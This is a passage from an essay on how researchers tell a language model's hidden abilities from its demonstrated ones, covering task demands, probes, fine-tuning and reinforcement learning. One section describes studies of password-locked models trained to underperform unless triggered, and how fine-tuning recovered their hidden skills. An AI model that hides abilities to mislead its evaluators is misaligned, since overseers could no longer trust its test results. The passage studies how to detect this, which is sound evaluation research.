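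Other differences remain after this treatment. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks on simple visual puzzles. The networks easily learned to judge whether two shapes touched, but all nine were at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one of these puzzles, people needed six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million. It is hard to think of an obstacle that would explain this failure, since the pictures were simple, there were only two possible answers, and even ducklings can do similar tasks. Firestone concludes that these networks probably lacked the ability, though he accepts that some other test might still reveal it.

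Philosophers dispute whether language models know anything, so it helps to define a model's competence without the word "knowledge". Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. Performance is how closely the system's behaviour meets that standard in a given test. They think researchers apply the distinction unevenly, because researchers ask whether a model's success came from a shortcut but rarely ask whether something other than a lack of competence caused a failure.

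In a sentence like "The keys that the man holds are rusty", "are" has to agree with "keys" and not with the nearer noun, "man". In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models when several clauses came between the subject and its verb. Lampinen noticed that the people had been given instructions, training and feedback, while the models got only the test sentences. In *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2023), he put a few examples in the prompt to make up for this. The models then did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

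A few examples are too little to teach a model English grammar, so they probably helped by clarifying the task, as the instructions had for the people. Lampinen's result undermines the earlier conclusion that people are better than models at processing grammar, because people and models had not taken the same test. It doesn't show that models process grammar the way people do.

It is also unfair to compare real models with idealised people, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation". *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of a linguist who requires near-perfect scores from a model but dismisses people's mistakes as slips of performance. To be consistent, the linguist could excuse some errors by both, or test both under matched conditions and count the errors of each.

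### Task demands and smaller models

Developmental psychologists use the term "task demand" for a challenge in a test that is unrelated to the ability they want to measure. Putting sums into stories, for example, adds the demand of understanding the stories, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself more difficult. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether task demands hold back weaker models more than stronger ones, as they hold back younger children more than older ones. They tested four abilities in 13 open models with between 1 and 70 billion weights, using a more demanding and a less demanding test of each ability.

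| Ability | More demanding test | Less demanding test |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a pattern of digits | The model writes the answer | Testers compare the probabilities it gives to listed answers |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer to a word problem | The model writes the answer | Testers compare the probabilities of the right and the tempting answer |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | A prompt asks which word comes next | Testers read off the probability of the right word |
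| Telling "Rachelle had bought that chair" from "Rachelle had bought that chairs" | A prompt asks which sentence is more grammatical | Testers compare the probabilities of the two sentences |

The less demanding tests generally gave higher scores, and the gap tended to be smaller for larger models. A statistical test confirmed this link with size for every ability except resisting a tempting answer. Some models did little better than guessing when a prompt asked which sentence was more grammatical, so a tester who relied on that question could easily have concluded that they had no grasp of grammar. Hu and Frank also tested ten versions of one model, saved at different points in its training. For both abilities they tested, the less demanding test gave higher scores earlier in training.

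The evidence is weaker for the first two rows of the table, because guessing could produce the same pattern. If a model can solve 10 per cent of problems and guesses on the rest, it will score 10 per cent when it writes its answers and 55 per cent when it chooses between two options. A model that can solve 90 per cent will score 90 and 95. The gap is much larger for the weaker model, even though the written test measures both models' ability accurately. The last two rows avoid this problem, because both grammar tests have two options and both word-prediction tests use the probability of the right word. However, Hu and Frank used only one wording for each of the more demanding prompts in those rows.

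How much a test score shows also depends on which ability one wants to know about. Someone who needs a model to write correct answers won't care that it gives the right answer a higher probability than one particular wrong answer. In the notation *x can do A, given C*, choosing the right answer and writing it may be different events A, and a model may be able to do one without the other.

### Which failures to excuse

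Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a system that fails a test of an ability must lack that ability. The opposite mistake is to attribute every failure to something other than a lack of the ability. Someone who does this can credit a model with any ability, whatever its test results, just as a spoon-bender who fails can blame the sceptics in the room.

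Millière and Rathkopf set two conditions for attributing a low score to an obstacle rather than to a missing ability. The obstacle must actually make performance worse, and it must be conceptually independent of the ability. The explicit grammar question meets both conditions. It lowered scores, and people can be sensitive to grammar without being able to answer questions about it, as young children show.

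Results on letter puzzles are harder to interpret. In one such puzzle, ABC changes to ABE, and the solver has to change MNO in the same way, to MNQ. Webb, Holyoak and Lu found in 2023 that language models matched or beat the average person on problems like this. Lewis and Mitchell then found that models did worse on the same kind of puzzle with a shuffled alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and his colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting the positions of letters, which the models did badly unless they could run code.

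Whether difficulty with counting excuses the models' failures on the shuffled puzzles depends on which ability is being tested. If the ability is seeing that two changes are alike, counting is a separate demand and the excuse may be good. If it is solving letter puzzles in any alphabet, counting is part of the ability, and the models lacked some of what it takes. If counting is the obstacle, models should do better on the shuffled puzzles when a program counts for them, and they should struggle with counting even when no analogy is involved. If they still failed with the counting done for them, we would have to reject this explanation.

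Researchers can explain some failures by looking inside the model. Nanda and colleagues trained small networks on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 is 2. The networks first memorised answers and later formed a general method, but for a while the memorised answers still spoiled their results on new sums. Someone who saw only those scores would have said that the networks hadn't learned to add. Researchers can rarely describe a large model's methods as clearly as they can for these small networks, which were trained on a single task.

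A system's score can also depend on how much calculation it does. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can repeat an internal calculation many times before it produces a word. Millière and Rathkopf describe how it handled a sentence about making lamps from glow sticks in jars, where someone "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". After a few repetitions the model preferred "jars", and after more it preferred "glow sticks", the correct answer. One sentence with two options is weak evidence, but the model's scores on reasoning benchmarks also rose with more repetitions. Millière and Rathkopf compare such cases to a student who can't solve a problem in her head but can with pen and paper.

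Millière and Rathkopf also warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", their term for dismissing a model's success because the model reached it in an unfamiliar way. A network, like a pocket calculator, can have the ability to add without adding as people do, as long as its method also works on sums it hasn't seen. They accept human thinking as a place to start looking, but not as the only proper standard, even if it is the only clear example we have. If the definition of an ability includes human biology, then no computer can have that ability by definition, and no experiment could bear on the question.

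### What models don't do unless someone asks

In the cases so far, a model failed to do something a tester wanted. A model may also never do something because nobody has asked it to. In *Learned but Not Expressed*, Shigemura (2026) checked whether models produce stories or advice in which a problem goes away without a cause, for instance through divine intervention or an unexplained coincidence. He gave GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro ten scenarios each, once as a request for a story and once as a request for advice, and repeated the whole set five times.

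None of the 300 answers contained such a solution. When he asked the three models directly for examples, they gave them in 25, 26 and 24 out of 30 trials, so they knew about miracles even though they left them out of the stories.

Shigemura describes the result as suppression of something the models had learned and suggests that it reflects their training on human preferences, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The models may have left out miracles for another reason, just as a novelist who has never written about ghosts may simply prefer other subjects. Showing that preference training was responsible would require comparing the models with versions that hadn't had it. The direct requests were also a different task, since listing examples of miracles is easier than building a story around one. Shigemura classified all the answers himself and counted unclear cases as ordinary solutions.

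The count of zero doesn't rule out occasional use, since a model that used such a solution in 1 per cent of its answers would still have about a 5 per cent chance of producing none in 300. The study is good evidence of what these models tend to write but, for the reason Ryle gave about the smoker, little evidence of what they are unable to write.

### Reading information from inside a model

Testers can also examine a model's internal calculations instead of its answers. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict some fact about the prompt from those numbers. This doesn't change the model's weights or require the model to write anything.

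Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, used probes to study how four open models represent users' requests. They gave each request three labels: whether it needs information from outside, whether it needs any processing such as a calculation, and whether carrying it out would change something in the world. Setting an alarm at a stated time, for example, needs no outside information or processing but does change something. They trained probes on 1,600 labelled requests and tested them on 920 others. They also described the labels to the models in a prompt with four worked examples, and asked them to label the same 920 requests. The results for the model Llama 3.1 8B were:

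| Label | Probe correct | Model correct when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Needs outside information | 97.3% | 78.8% |
| Needs processing | 97.3% | 88.8% |
| Changes something in the world | 99.2% | 98.0% |
| All three correct | 94.0% | 68.0% |

For the other three models, the probes got all three labels right on 92 to 95 per cent of requests, while the models themselves did so on 54 to 69 per cent. One possible explanation is that the models represent the correct labels internally but can't output them.

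But the models were at a disadvantage here too, as they were in the comparison that Lampinen criticised, because they were given four examples while the probes learned from 1,600. Much of the information was also in the wording of the requests. Simple text classifiers without access to the four models got all three labels right on 83 to 86 per cent of requests, so the hidden states added only about 8 to 11 percentage points for Llama. The hidden states helped more on 220 requests with misleading wording, where Llama's probes scored 60 per cent and the text classifiers 36 to 39 per cent. One such request gives the number of cables in a report titled "Current Stock", then asks for that number. The title suggests looking up live data, though the answer is already in the request.

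Even a perfect probe wouldn't show that the model can use what the probe finds. A tree's rings record its age, but the ability to read them belongs to the forester. Choo and colleagues say they didn't test whether the models use the information when choosing or running tools. *Agentic Large Language Models* adds that a powerful enough probe may learn to do the task itself, in which case its success is even weaker evidence about the model.

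The best way to find out whether a model uses some information is to change that information and see whether the model's output changes. The same textbook describes Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It never saw a board or the rules, but probes could recover the positions of the pieces from its hidden states. When the researchers edited this internal representation of the board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board rather than the real one, so it was using the information to predict moves. This is evidence of an ability to predict legal moves, but not of an ability to describe the board in words, which would also require a connection from the hidden states to the right sentence.

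Hu and Frank's measurements were closer to the model's behaviour than a probe's are, because they came directly from the probabilities used to choose the model's words, without training a classifier. If the right word has a high probability, the model will usually write it when it continues the text. A fact that only a probe can recover may have no effect on what the model writes.

Chomsky denied that knowing a language is an ability. He argued that someone who loses her speech through a brain injury, and later recovers it without lessons, must have kept her knowledge in the meantime. One could similarly say that the models in Choo and colleagues' experiment have knowledge but lack the ability to state it. But the woman's recovery is evidence that she kept her knowledge. For a model, we would want to see some condition under which it uses the information, or at least an experiment like the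 one with the Othello board.

A model can sometimes produce an answer before it has written out how to reach it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tested three models that normally write out their reasoning, cutting the reasoning short at various points and making the models answer immediately. With no written reasoning, the largest model got about a fifth of 250 school maths problems right in languages such as English, French and Chinese.

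Liu and colleagues call this "latent reasoning", meaning calculation that the model doesn't write down. To measure it, they multiply the accuracy at each cut by the share of correct cases in which the answer hadn't yet appeared in the text, then average over all the cuts. In English, the smallest model scored 0.38 on the school problems but only 0.03 on competition problems. The models also seem to have memorised some of the problems, which would let them answer without reasoning. Still, the models produced the early answers themselves, so these are better evidence of an ability than answers extracted by a probe would be.

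### The statistical sense of "latent ability"

Psychologists who design tests use "latent" differently. In the statistical sense, a latent ability is a quantity that nobody observes directly and that researchers infer from scores. It is latent in this sense even when the person is showing everything she can do. Item response theory is the usual way of estimating it. In its simplest form, each test-taker has one number for ability, each question has one number for difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer is:

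*1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))*

Here "exp" means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters.

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| −2 | 12% |
| −1 | 27% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |

Researchers can compare test-takers who answered different questions, because the ability estimate accounts for how hard the questions were. One extra point of ability raises the chance of a correct answer by 23 percentage points for a test-taker who started at 50 per cent, but by only about 7 for one who started at 88 per cent.

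Suppose a model has an ability of 0 and answers questions with a difficulty of 0, so it gets 50 per cent right. A tester writes a clearer prompt, and the model gets 73 per cent. She can record this as a rise in ability from 0 to 1 or a fall in difficulty from 0 to −1. Both descriptions put ability 1 above difficulty and therefore predict the same score, so she can't tell from the score which is right.

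The ability went up if she puts the prompt into *x*, treating the model and its prompt as one test-taker, but the question got easier if she puts the prompt into *C*, treating it as part of the question. The model's weights didn't change, which is a reason to prefer the second description, but that reason comes from knowing how the model works and not from the formula.

More data can sometimes help decide between the two descriptions. If the new prompt improves the model's results on word problems but not on plain sums, the natural description is that the word problems became easier. If it helps one model and no others, it can't simply have made the questions easier for everyone. But if it raises every model by one point on every question, no further results of this kind will help.

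Hu and Frank's results don't fit the simplest form of the theory very well. If a task demand only added a fixed amount of difficulty, it would take the same number of points from every model. They measured most of their gaps on a scale where this should hold, but the gaps tended to be larger for smaller models. Some of this may be due to guessing, which the simple formula also leaves out. Whatever guessing doesn't explain would require at least a second ability, for coping with the format of the test.

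In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), the psychologists Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued that researchers who use latent variable models treat the variable as a common cause of the answers. This use doesn't fit the view that a latent variable is only a convenient summary of scores rather than something real, because a summary can't cause the things it summarises. They contrasted this with socioeconomic status, which researchers calculate from things like income and education. A person's status falls because she loses her income, not the other way round.

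This argument is about what researchers commit themselves to when they use such a model, and a good fit to the scores doesn't prove them right. Borsboom and his colleagues also pointed out that a variable that explains differences between people need not correspond to anything that works the same way inside each of them. Similarly, a single scale might rank fifty AI models accurately even if no single ability produces each model's answers.

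The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses item response theory to combine scores from many benchmarks. It gives each AI model one number for ability, and each benchmark one number for difficulty and another for how steeply scores rise with ability. Models tested on different benchmarks can then be compared on one scale, provided there is enough overlap in the benchmarks used.

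A realist could take the index to measure a general ability that makes a model better at everything. But scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge would rise together even if the abilities were separate, because developers who spend more on training tend to improve all three. The index would then summarize separate abilities, much as socioeconomic status summarizes income, education and occupation. It could still predict a model's score on a new benchmark, which is enough for many purposes.

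On either reading, the index does not detect abilities that models aren't showing. If the software used for every benchmark deleted a model's earlier reasoning, the model would get low scores and so a low ability estimate, even if it would do much better with that reasoning kept.

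## Bringing out an ability or teaching it

When a model's score rises after fine-tuning, the model may have had the ability before fine-tuning or may have learned it during fine-tuning. Aristotle illustrated this difference with a person's knowledge of grammar.

### Three kinds of knower

Aristotle, in *On the Soul*, says that we call someone "a knower" in three senses. A man who has never had a lesson is a knower because human beings are the kind of thing that can learn. A man who has studied grammar is a knower because he can use his knowledge whenever he likes, as long as nothing outside him prevents it. A man who is using his grammar now, say to recognise a letter A, is a knower in the fullest sense.

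The untaught man needs lessons, which change him by replacing ignorance with knowledge. In *Aristotle on ‘First Transitions’ in De Anima II 5*, Bowin calls this kind of change a "first transition". The educated man can start using his grammar without further lessons. Aristotle thought it wrong even to say that using knowledge alters the person who has it, just as building a house doesn't alter a builder.

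Aristotle also noticed that the two kinds of potential have no separate names. People say of both a boy and a grown man that he may become a general, though the boy has to grow up first. "This model could write Welsh" is ambiguous in the same way. It may mean that the model would write Welsh if asked, or that it would learn Welsh if trained.

The untaught man, like Ryle's Richard Roe, has only an ability to acquire an ability. The notation *x can do A, given C* can hide this, because C can include "three years of lessons". Almost anyone can speak Finnish, given three years of lessons. A network with random weights can do whatever any trained network of the same design can do, given the same training. These claims are true, but if they were enough for a latent ability, every skill would be latent in everyone who could learn it.

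I think it would be too strict to let C include only things that leave the bearer unchanged, since that would exclude all training. Suppose a pianist with severe stage fright can play in public after an hour with a hypnotist. The hypnotist has changed her, but nobody would say he taught her the piano. Similarly, a little fine-tuning may only stop a model from refusing, or show it which of several things the user wants. So we need evidence of what the training contributed.

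### How much the training had to supply

Someone who can play a difficult piano piece after ten minutes with a teacher could almost certainly play the piano already. Researchers have looked for similarly small amounts of training that bring out abilities in language models. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could close up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95 per cent of the gap took thousands or tens of thousands of weights, still a tiny fraction of the billions that such models often have.

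Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure the contribution in bits. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it, and measure how much shorter the program can be if it has access to the model's weights. The program includes any training data, prompt or changed weights that it uses, so all three ways of adapting a model can be compared on one scale. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, but every program that reaches the score gives an upper limit. For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough to get strong results from models with 3 to 32 billion weights.

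They also compared versions of two models from different stages of training. Strong results first became reachable after pretraining, the long initial stage of learning to predict text, but the best results typically took programs of megabytes or even gigabytes. After the developers trained the models further, much shorter programs reached the same scores. If each weight takes two bytes, a one-gigabyte program is a sixth of the size of the smallest model, so it could contain much of the ability itself rather than just bring out one the model already had.

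The measure counts information but not computation. A short program can make a random network play Go against itself until it beats any human, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did, and nobody would say that the program brought out a skill the random network already had. The definition gets this case right, because access to the random weights doesn't make the program any shorter. But strangely, the trained network's weights also count as containing very little information about Go, because a short program can produce the same skill without them.

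Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, look at how the information arrives during training. Each correct answer in the training data has a cost in bits, which is low if the model expected the answer. An answer to which the model gave a probability of one half costs one bit, and one to which it gave a quarter costs two. The excess description length, or EDL, for *n* examples is:

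*EDL = total cost of the n answers as the model first meets them − n × the final model's average cost per new answer*

The EDL estimates how much the model has learned that also helps with new questions. If someone shuffles the labels at random, there is nothing general to learn, so the EDL should be about zero however long the training lasts.

Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, and both start by guessing, with a loss of one bit per answer. The loss falls to 0.1 bits per answer after 10 examples for one model and after 1,000 for the other, and stays there.

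| Training examples | EDL per example, model that catches on after 10 | EDL per example, model that catches on after 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.0009 | 0.09 |

Both models start and finish with the same scores, but the first absorbs 9 bits in total and the second absorbs 900. Donoway and colleagues expect EDL per example to fall from the start when training brings out an ability, and to rise at first when training teaches one.

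A single example can sometimes be enough to bring out an ability. As they point out, "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all reasonable responses to "What is 2 + 2?" A model that can add may still give the wrong kind of response, and one worked example shows which kind the user wants.

Donoway and colleagues announce supporting experiments on arithmetic and reasoning, but leave the details to a companion paper. In the most interesting one, they taught models a skill, such as multiplication, and then measured how the models learned a related task. Learning the task then looked like elicitation instead of teaching, and the amount of information it required fell by a factor of 10 to 100. This is good evidence for the measure, because the researchers knew when the models had acquired the skill. But models quickly learn to write answers in the expected format, so early progress may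 have little to do with the ability. The researchers therefore recommend scoring only the answer itself.

### Whether the data contained the answer

Even a small amount of training can give a model what it needs to pass a test. If the twenty training examples include the twenty test questions, the model can pass by memorising them. Worked solutions help less obviously, but they may teach the model a method it didn't have. It is easier to believe that training brought out an existing ability when no answers came from outside the model.

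Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to do exactly this. They gave a pretrained model questions with proposed answers, and had it decide which answers were right and then train on its own decisions. Their algorithm begins by labelling about eight examples at random. It then repeatedly picks an example, asks the model which label best fits the labels on the others, and removes contradictions, such as two different answers to one sum both marked "true". It keeps a change if the set as a whole scores better, and occasionally even if it doesn't. The score is:

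*α × how well the model can predict each label from the rest − the number of contradictions*

The number α sets the balance between the two parts. Without the penalty for contradictions, the algorithm could sometimes do well by giving every example the same label.

| Task | Accuracy after training on the model's own labels | Accuracy after training on outside labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% |
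| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% |

The outside labels came from individual human annotators for the choice between replies and were the benchmark's own correct labels for the other tasks. Before this training, the models often did no better than chance on the first three tasks, even with a carefully designed prompt. People scored only about 60 per cent on the blog posts, so training on their answers would have been a poor way to find out what the model could do.

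The random starting labels couldn't have taught the model the tasks, so most of what it used must have come from pretraining. It may have seen some of the benchmark answers during pretraining, but Wen and colleagues couldn't check this. They found that the model's labels worked better than equally accurate labels with random mistakes, which suggests that the model's labels followed a standard it already had.

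They also designed a task on which the method should fail. They generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and chose to prefer that one. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. It did no better than chance, because it could not infer their preference from what it had learned about good poetry.

The model could surely have found the word "sun" in a poem. It lacked a fact about the readers' taste, which one sentence in the prompt would presumably have supplied. So when unsupervised elicitation fails, the tester can conclude that the model didn't already apply her standard, but not that it couldn't apply it if she explained it.

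Testers can also check how far an improvement spreads. If a model trains on sums written in French and then gets better at sums in Welsh, the French examples didn't teach it Welsh. It probably already knew Welsh and needed help with either the arithmetic or the format. If the model improves only on the questions it trained on, that suggests it memorised them. Spread alone doesn't show that the ability was there before training, since a child who learns to carry the ten can also do sums her teacher never set. It is stronger evidence when the model had little training.

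### A control that never had the ability

The most direct check is to give the same training to a model that lacks the ability. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can already translate an obscure language. Her control is a copy that its developers trained in the same way but without any text in that language. She fine-tunes both models on the same few sentences.

| | Before training | After training |
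|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 5% | 80% |
| Control | 5% | 12% |

The sentences were not enough to teach the language, since the control gained only 7 points, some of which may come from learning the format. The candidate gained 75 points, probably because it already had most of its ability in the language.

That explanation depends on a well-matched control. If a man and a parrot take the same grammar course, only the man will pass, even if he knew no grammar at the start. The difference shows that he had what Aristotle called the potential to learn. Similarly, a candidate that had never seen the language but knew several related ones might learn it much faster than a control that knew none, so the control should know the related languages too. Fast learning also becomes a less plausible explanation as the amount of training shrinks.

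Now suppose the tester trains both models on thousands of sentences instead, and both reach 80 per cent. The training was enough to teach the control, so the candidate's improvement no longer shows whether it already knew the language. Similarly, a beginner and a lapsed speaker may both pass an exam after a year of Finnish lessons. The tester should compare the two models' progress during training.

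| Training sentences | Candidate | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 74% | 7% |
| 5,000 | 80% | 80% |

She should again conclude from these figures that the candidate probably knew the language, since it had almost finished improving before the control began to improve. If both had improved at the same rate, the simplest conclusion would be that both learned the language from her.

A control like this is expensive for large commercial models because it requires repeating the pretraining without the relevant data. A smaller or older model is cheaper, but it differs from the candidate in many other ways and may just learn more slowly.

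### Finding abilities that researchers know are there

Another approach is to start with models that certainly have an ability and test whether elicitation brings it out. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues did this with models that performed well only when the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore full performance without the password. Training on one hidden skill could also restore others. When the researchers could score answers but had no demonstrations, reinforcement learning often worked too.

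*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of techniques and included models whose abilities were harder to recover. Fine-tuning worked best. Putting examples in the prompt, or writing the beginning of the model's answer for it, worked moderately well, while directly adjusting the model's internal activity was ineffective.

The kind of task also mattered. On a multiple-choice test, Hofstätter and colleagues could use many methods to recover the hidden ability from the password models, and combining methods helped. It was somewhat harder with the more resistant models, but combinations still worked quite well. On open-ended programming problems, only fine-tuning and training against refusals recovered the ability from the resistant models. A tester who had tried only prompts might have concluded that those models couldn't program.

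Both studies therefore show that a failed attempt at elicitation can be weak evidence that an ability is missing, especially if the task is open-ended and the tester used only prompts. They provide less evidence about the opposite mistake of training an ability into a model and then reporting that it was already there. Researchers had also deliberately hidden the abilities in these experiments, and an ability that a model doesn't show for some other reason may be easier or harder to bring out.

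### Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability

The largest dispute over whether training brings out an ability or teaches it concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This general kind of training can teach new abilities even when nobody shows the model a solution. AlphaZero, for example, learned Go from wins and losses alone.

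Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on mathematics, programming and visual puzzles. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the original version of a model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more of the problems within 128 attempts. In a separate training run, average success on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of those problems that the model solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

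A high pass@k can come from varied guessing, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind some of the rare successes. They looked at 25 school maths problems that the original model got right less than 5 per cent of the time, and found at least one properly reasoned solution to 24 of them. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests. For two competition problems, they checked how likely the original model was to produce the trained model's solutions, and found that these were among the kinds of solution the original model already tended to write.

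They conclude that RLVR makes existing successes more frequent without adding new ways of reasoning. They contrast it with distillation, in which a model trains on the written reasoning of a stronger one. A distilled model beat the original model at every number of attempts they compared. This fits the test of what the data contained, because distillation data include a teacher's worked solutions.

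Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, explain how making existing successes more frequent can look like a new ability. They consider an ideal form of training that rewards success but penalises moving away from the original model. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and β is the strength of the penalty, their formula implies that:

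*new odds of a right answer = old odds × e^(1/β)*

With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 22,000. A model that was right once in 1,000 attempts would then be right 96 per cent of the time, while one that was right once in a billion attempts would still be right only about once in 45,000. A weaker penalty would raise both figures, but real training can reinforce only the answers that the model produces. In eight attempts at a problem, a model has about a 0.8 per cent chance of producing the one-in-1,000 answer and practically no chance of producing the one-in-a-billion answer.

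Li and Liu ask whether a model could practically have produced an answer before training, within a limited number of attempts and amount of computation. They don't ask whether the answer was possible at all, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text. Training counts as elicitation if it makes answers that were already within those limits more frequent, and as creation if it extends the range of answers the model can practically produce. The same improvement can therefore be elicitation for someone who can make a million attempts and creation for someone who can make only ten. This is reasonable if both state their limits, but it means there is no single answer to whether the ability was latent.

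The dispute also depends on how reliable an ability has to be. On Jaster's account, a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts lacks the ability to solve it, so RLVR can create an ability even if every step of the reasoning was there before training. On the modal analysis, one possible success is enough, so the model already had the ability. Yue and colleagues can accept either use of the word "ability", because their claim is about where the successful reasoning came from.

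### Replies from longer training

One reply to Yue and colleagues, associated with the 2025 method ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), is that ordinary training runs stop too soon. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives some support to each side. It examines 29 school maths problems that a small model failed when it always chose its most probable next token, but solved after RLVR. The original model solved each of the 29 at least once in 64 attempts, and was right on about 23.5 per cent of single attempts, so it could already solve them before RLVR. In another experiment, much of the early improvement came from formatting, and training seemed to have levelled off. But after 2,000 more steps, accuracy rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent, even when the scoring was lenient about format.

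*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) provides a stronger case for teaching, using a family of programming puzzles. The starting model solved none of them completely, even with 128 attempts at each. After training in stages on 742 puzzles, it solved all 100 in a separate test set, so it can't simply have memorised the answers. If the starting model had failed all 128 attempts at each of those 100 puzzles, its average success rate on them was probably below 1 in 4,000. It may already have been able to solve parts of them, but it is hard to say that training only made existing successes more frequent.

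*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a model had failed in all of 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, while other problems that had been solvable no longer were. Some of these changes would appear without any training, because a model that solves a problem once in 300 attempts on average has a 43 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row and a 57 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256. A further experiment gives more convincing evidence. A model trained only on problems that it had failed eight times out of eight did better than the original on difficult benchmarks, even with 256 attempts.

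Losses like these could explain why the two sides get different results. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that after RLVR, a model is most likely to lose the ability to solve problems that the original model rarely solved, and proposes leaving its behaviour on those problems unchanged. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) argues that models can forget how to solve easier problems while learning to solve hard ones. This forgetting hides the gain in areas where they have trained heavily, but they forget little in less familiar areas, so the gain shows up in pass@k there. If this is right, a model may have learned something new even if the total number of problems it can solve has fallen.

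But evidence from inside models mostly suggests that RLVR brings out abilities they already have. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* also reports that the features models use stay largely unchanged during RLVR. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that RLVR changes which answers a model gives, but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. A model could still learn a new ability, though, by combining the same features in new ways.

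*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR improves a model at small steps it can already do, and so lets it complete long chains of reasoning it couldn't complete before. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It will solve the problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 95 per cent, it will solve the problem about 60 per cent of the time. The training has brought out the model's ability to do the steps. Whether it has also taught the model to solve the problem depends on whether putting the steps together counts as a further skill.

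The best way to settle such cases is to control what a model learned before reinforcement learning began. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) did this with artificial reasoning problems built from known steps. Reinforcement learning increased the share of problems that models could solve within 128 attempts, but only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were hard yet within reach. The models had little to learn from problems they had already mastered, and they would have solved problems far beyond them too rarely to earn much reward.

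## Why an ability can disappear and come back

Training can take an ability away as well as bring one out. A language model that answers almost every question about one group of people may get nine in ten of those questions wrong after a short round of training on another group, and more training may then restore nearly all the right answers. This loss and return don't show whether the model had the ability all along, as in the examples of the fire and the gem.

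### Three explanations and what they predict

Suppose a pianist plays well in January, can't play in March and plays well again in June. In the terms used for the tennis player, she may have lost the basis of her ability in a stroke and rebuilt it by learning again. Or the basis may have survived, but severe stage fright was a mask that kept her from using it. Or she may have lacked an enabling condition, such as a piano, or a trigger, such as the wish to play.

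| Explanation | How fast the ability returns | How much returns | What brings it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis destroyed and rebuilt | About as slowly as she first learned, unless related skills help | Only what the new lessons cover or imply | Lessons or practice that supply the lost content |
| Access to an intact basis blocked | As fast as the block goes away | Everything behind the block, including pieces she hasn't practised since | Removing the block or finding a way around it |
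| Trigger or means missing | At once | Everything | A piano, or a reason to play |

Speed of recovery is the easiest of these to measure, but it can mislead. A pianist with her arm in a plaster cast may be unable to play for six weeks even though she still knows her pieces, while someone who has forgotten a four-digit code can learn it again in seconds. The amount that returns is often more informative. If the pianist knew forty pieces, rehearses five and can then play all forty, she can't have learned the notes of the other thirty-five from those rehearsals.

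More than one explanation can be true of the same person. A stroke may destroy a pianist's memory of some pieces and leave her memory of others intact but hard to retrieve. She may also be unable to play because she has sold her piano.

### Rats with no reason to hurry

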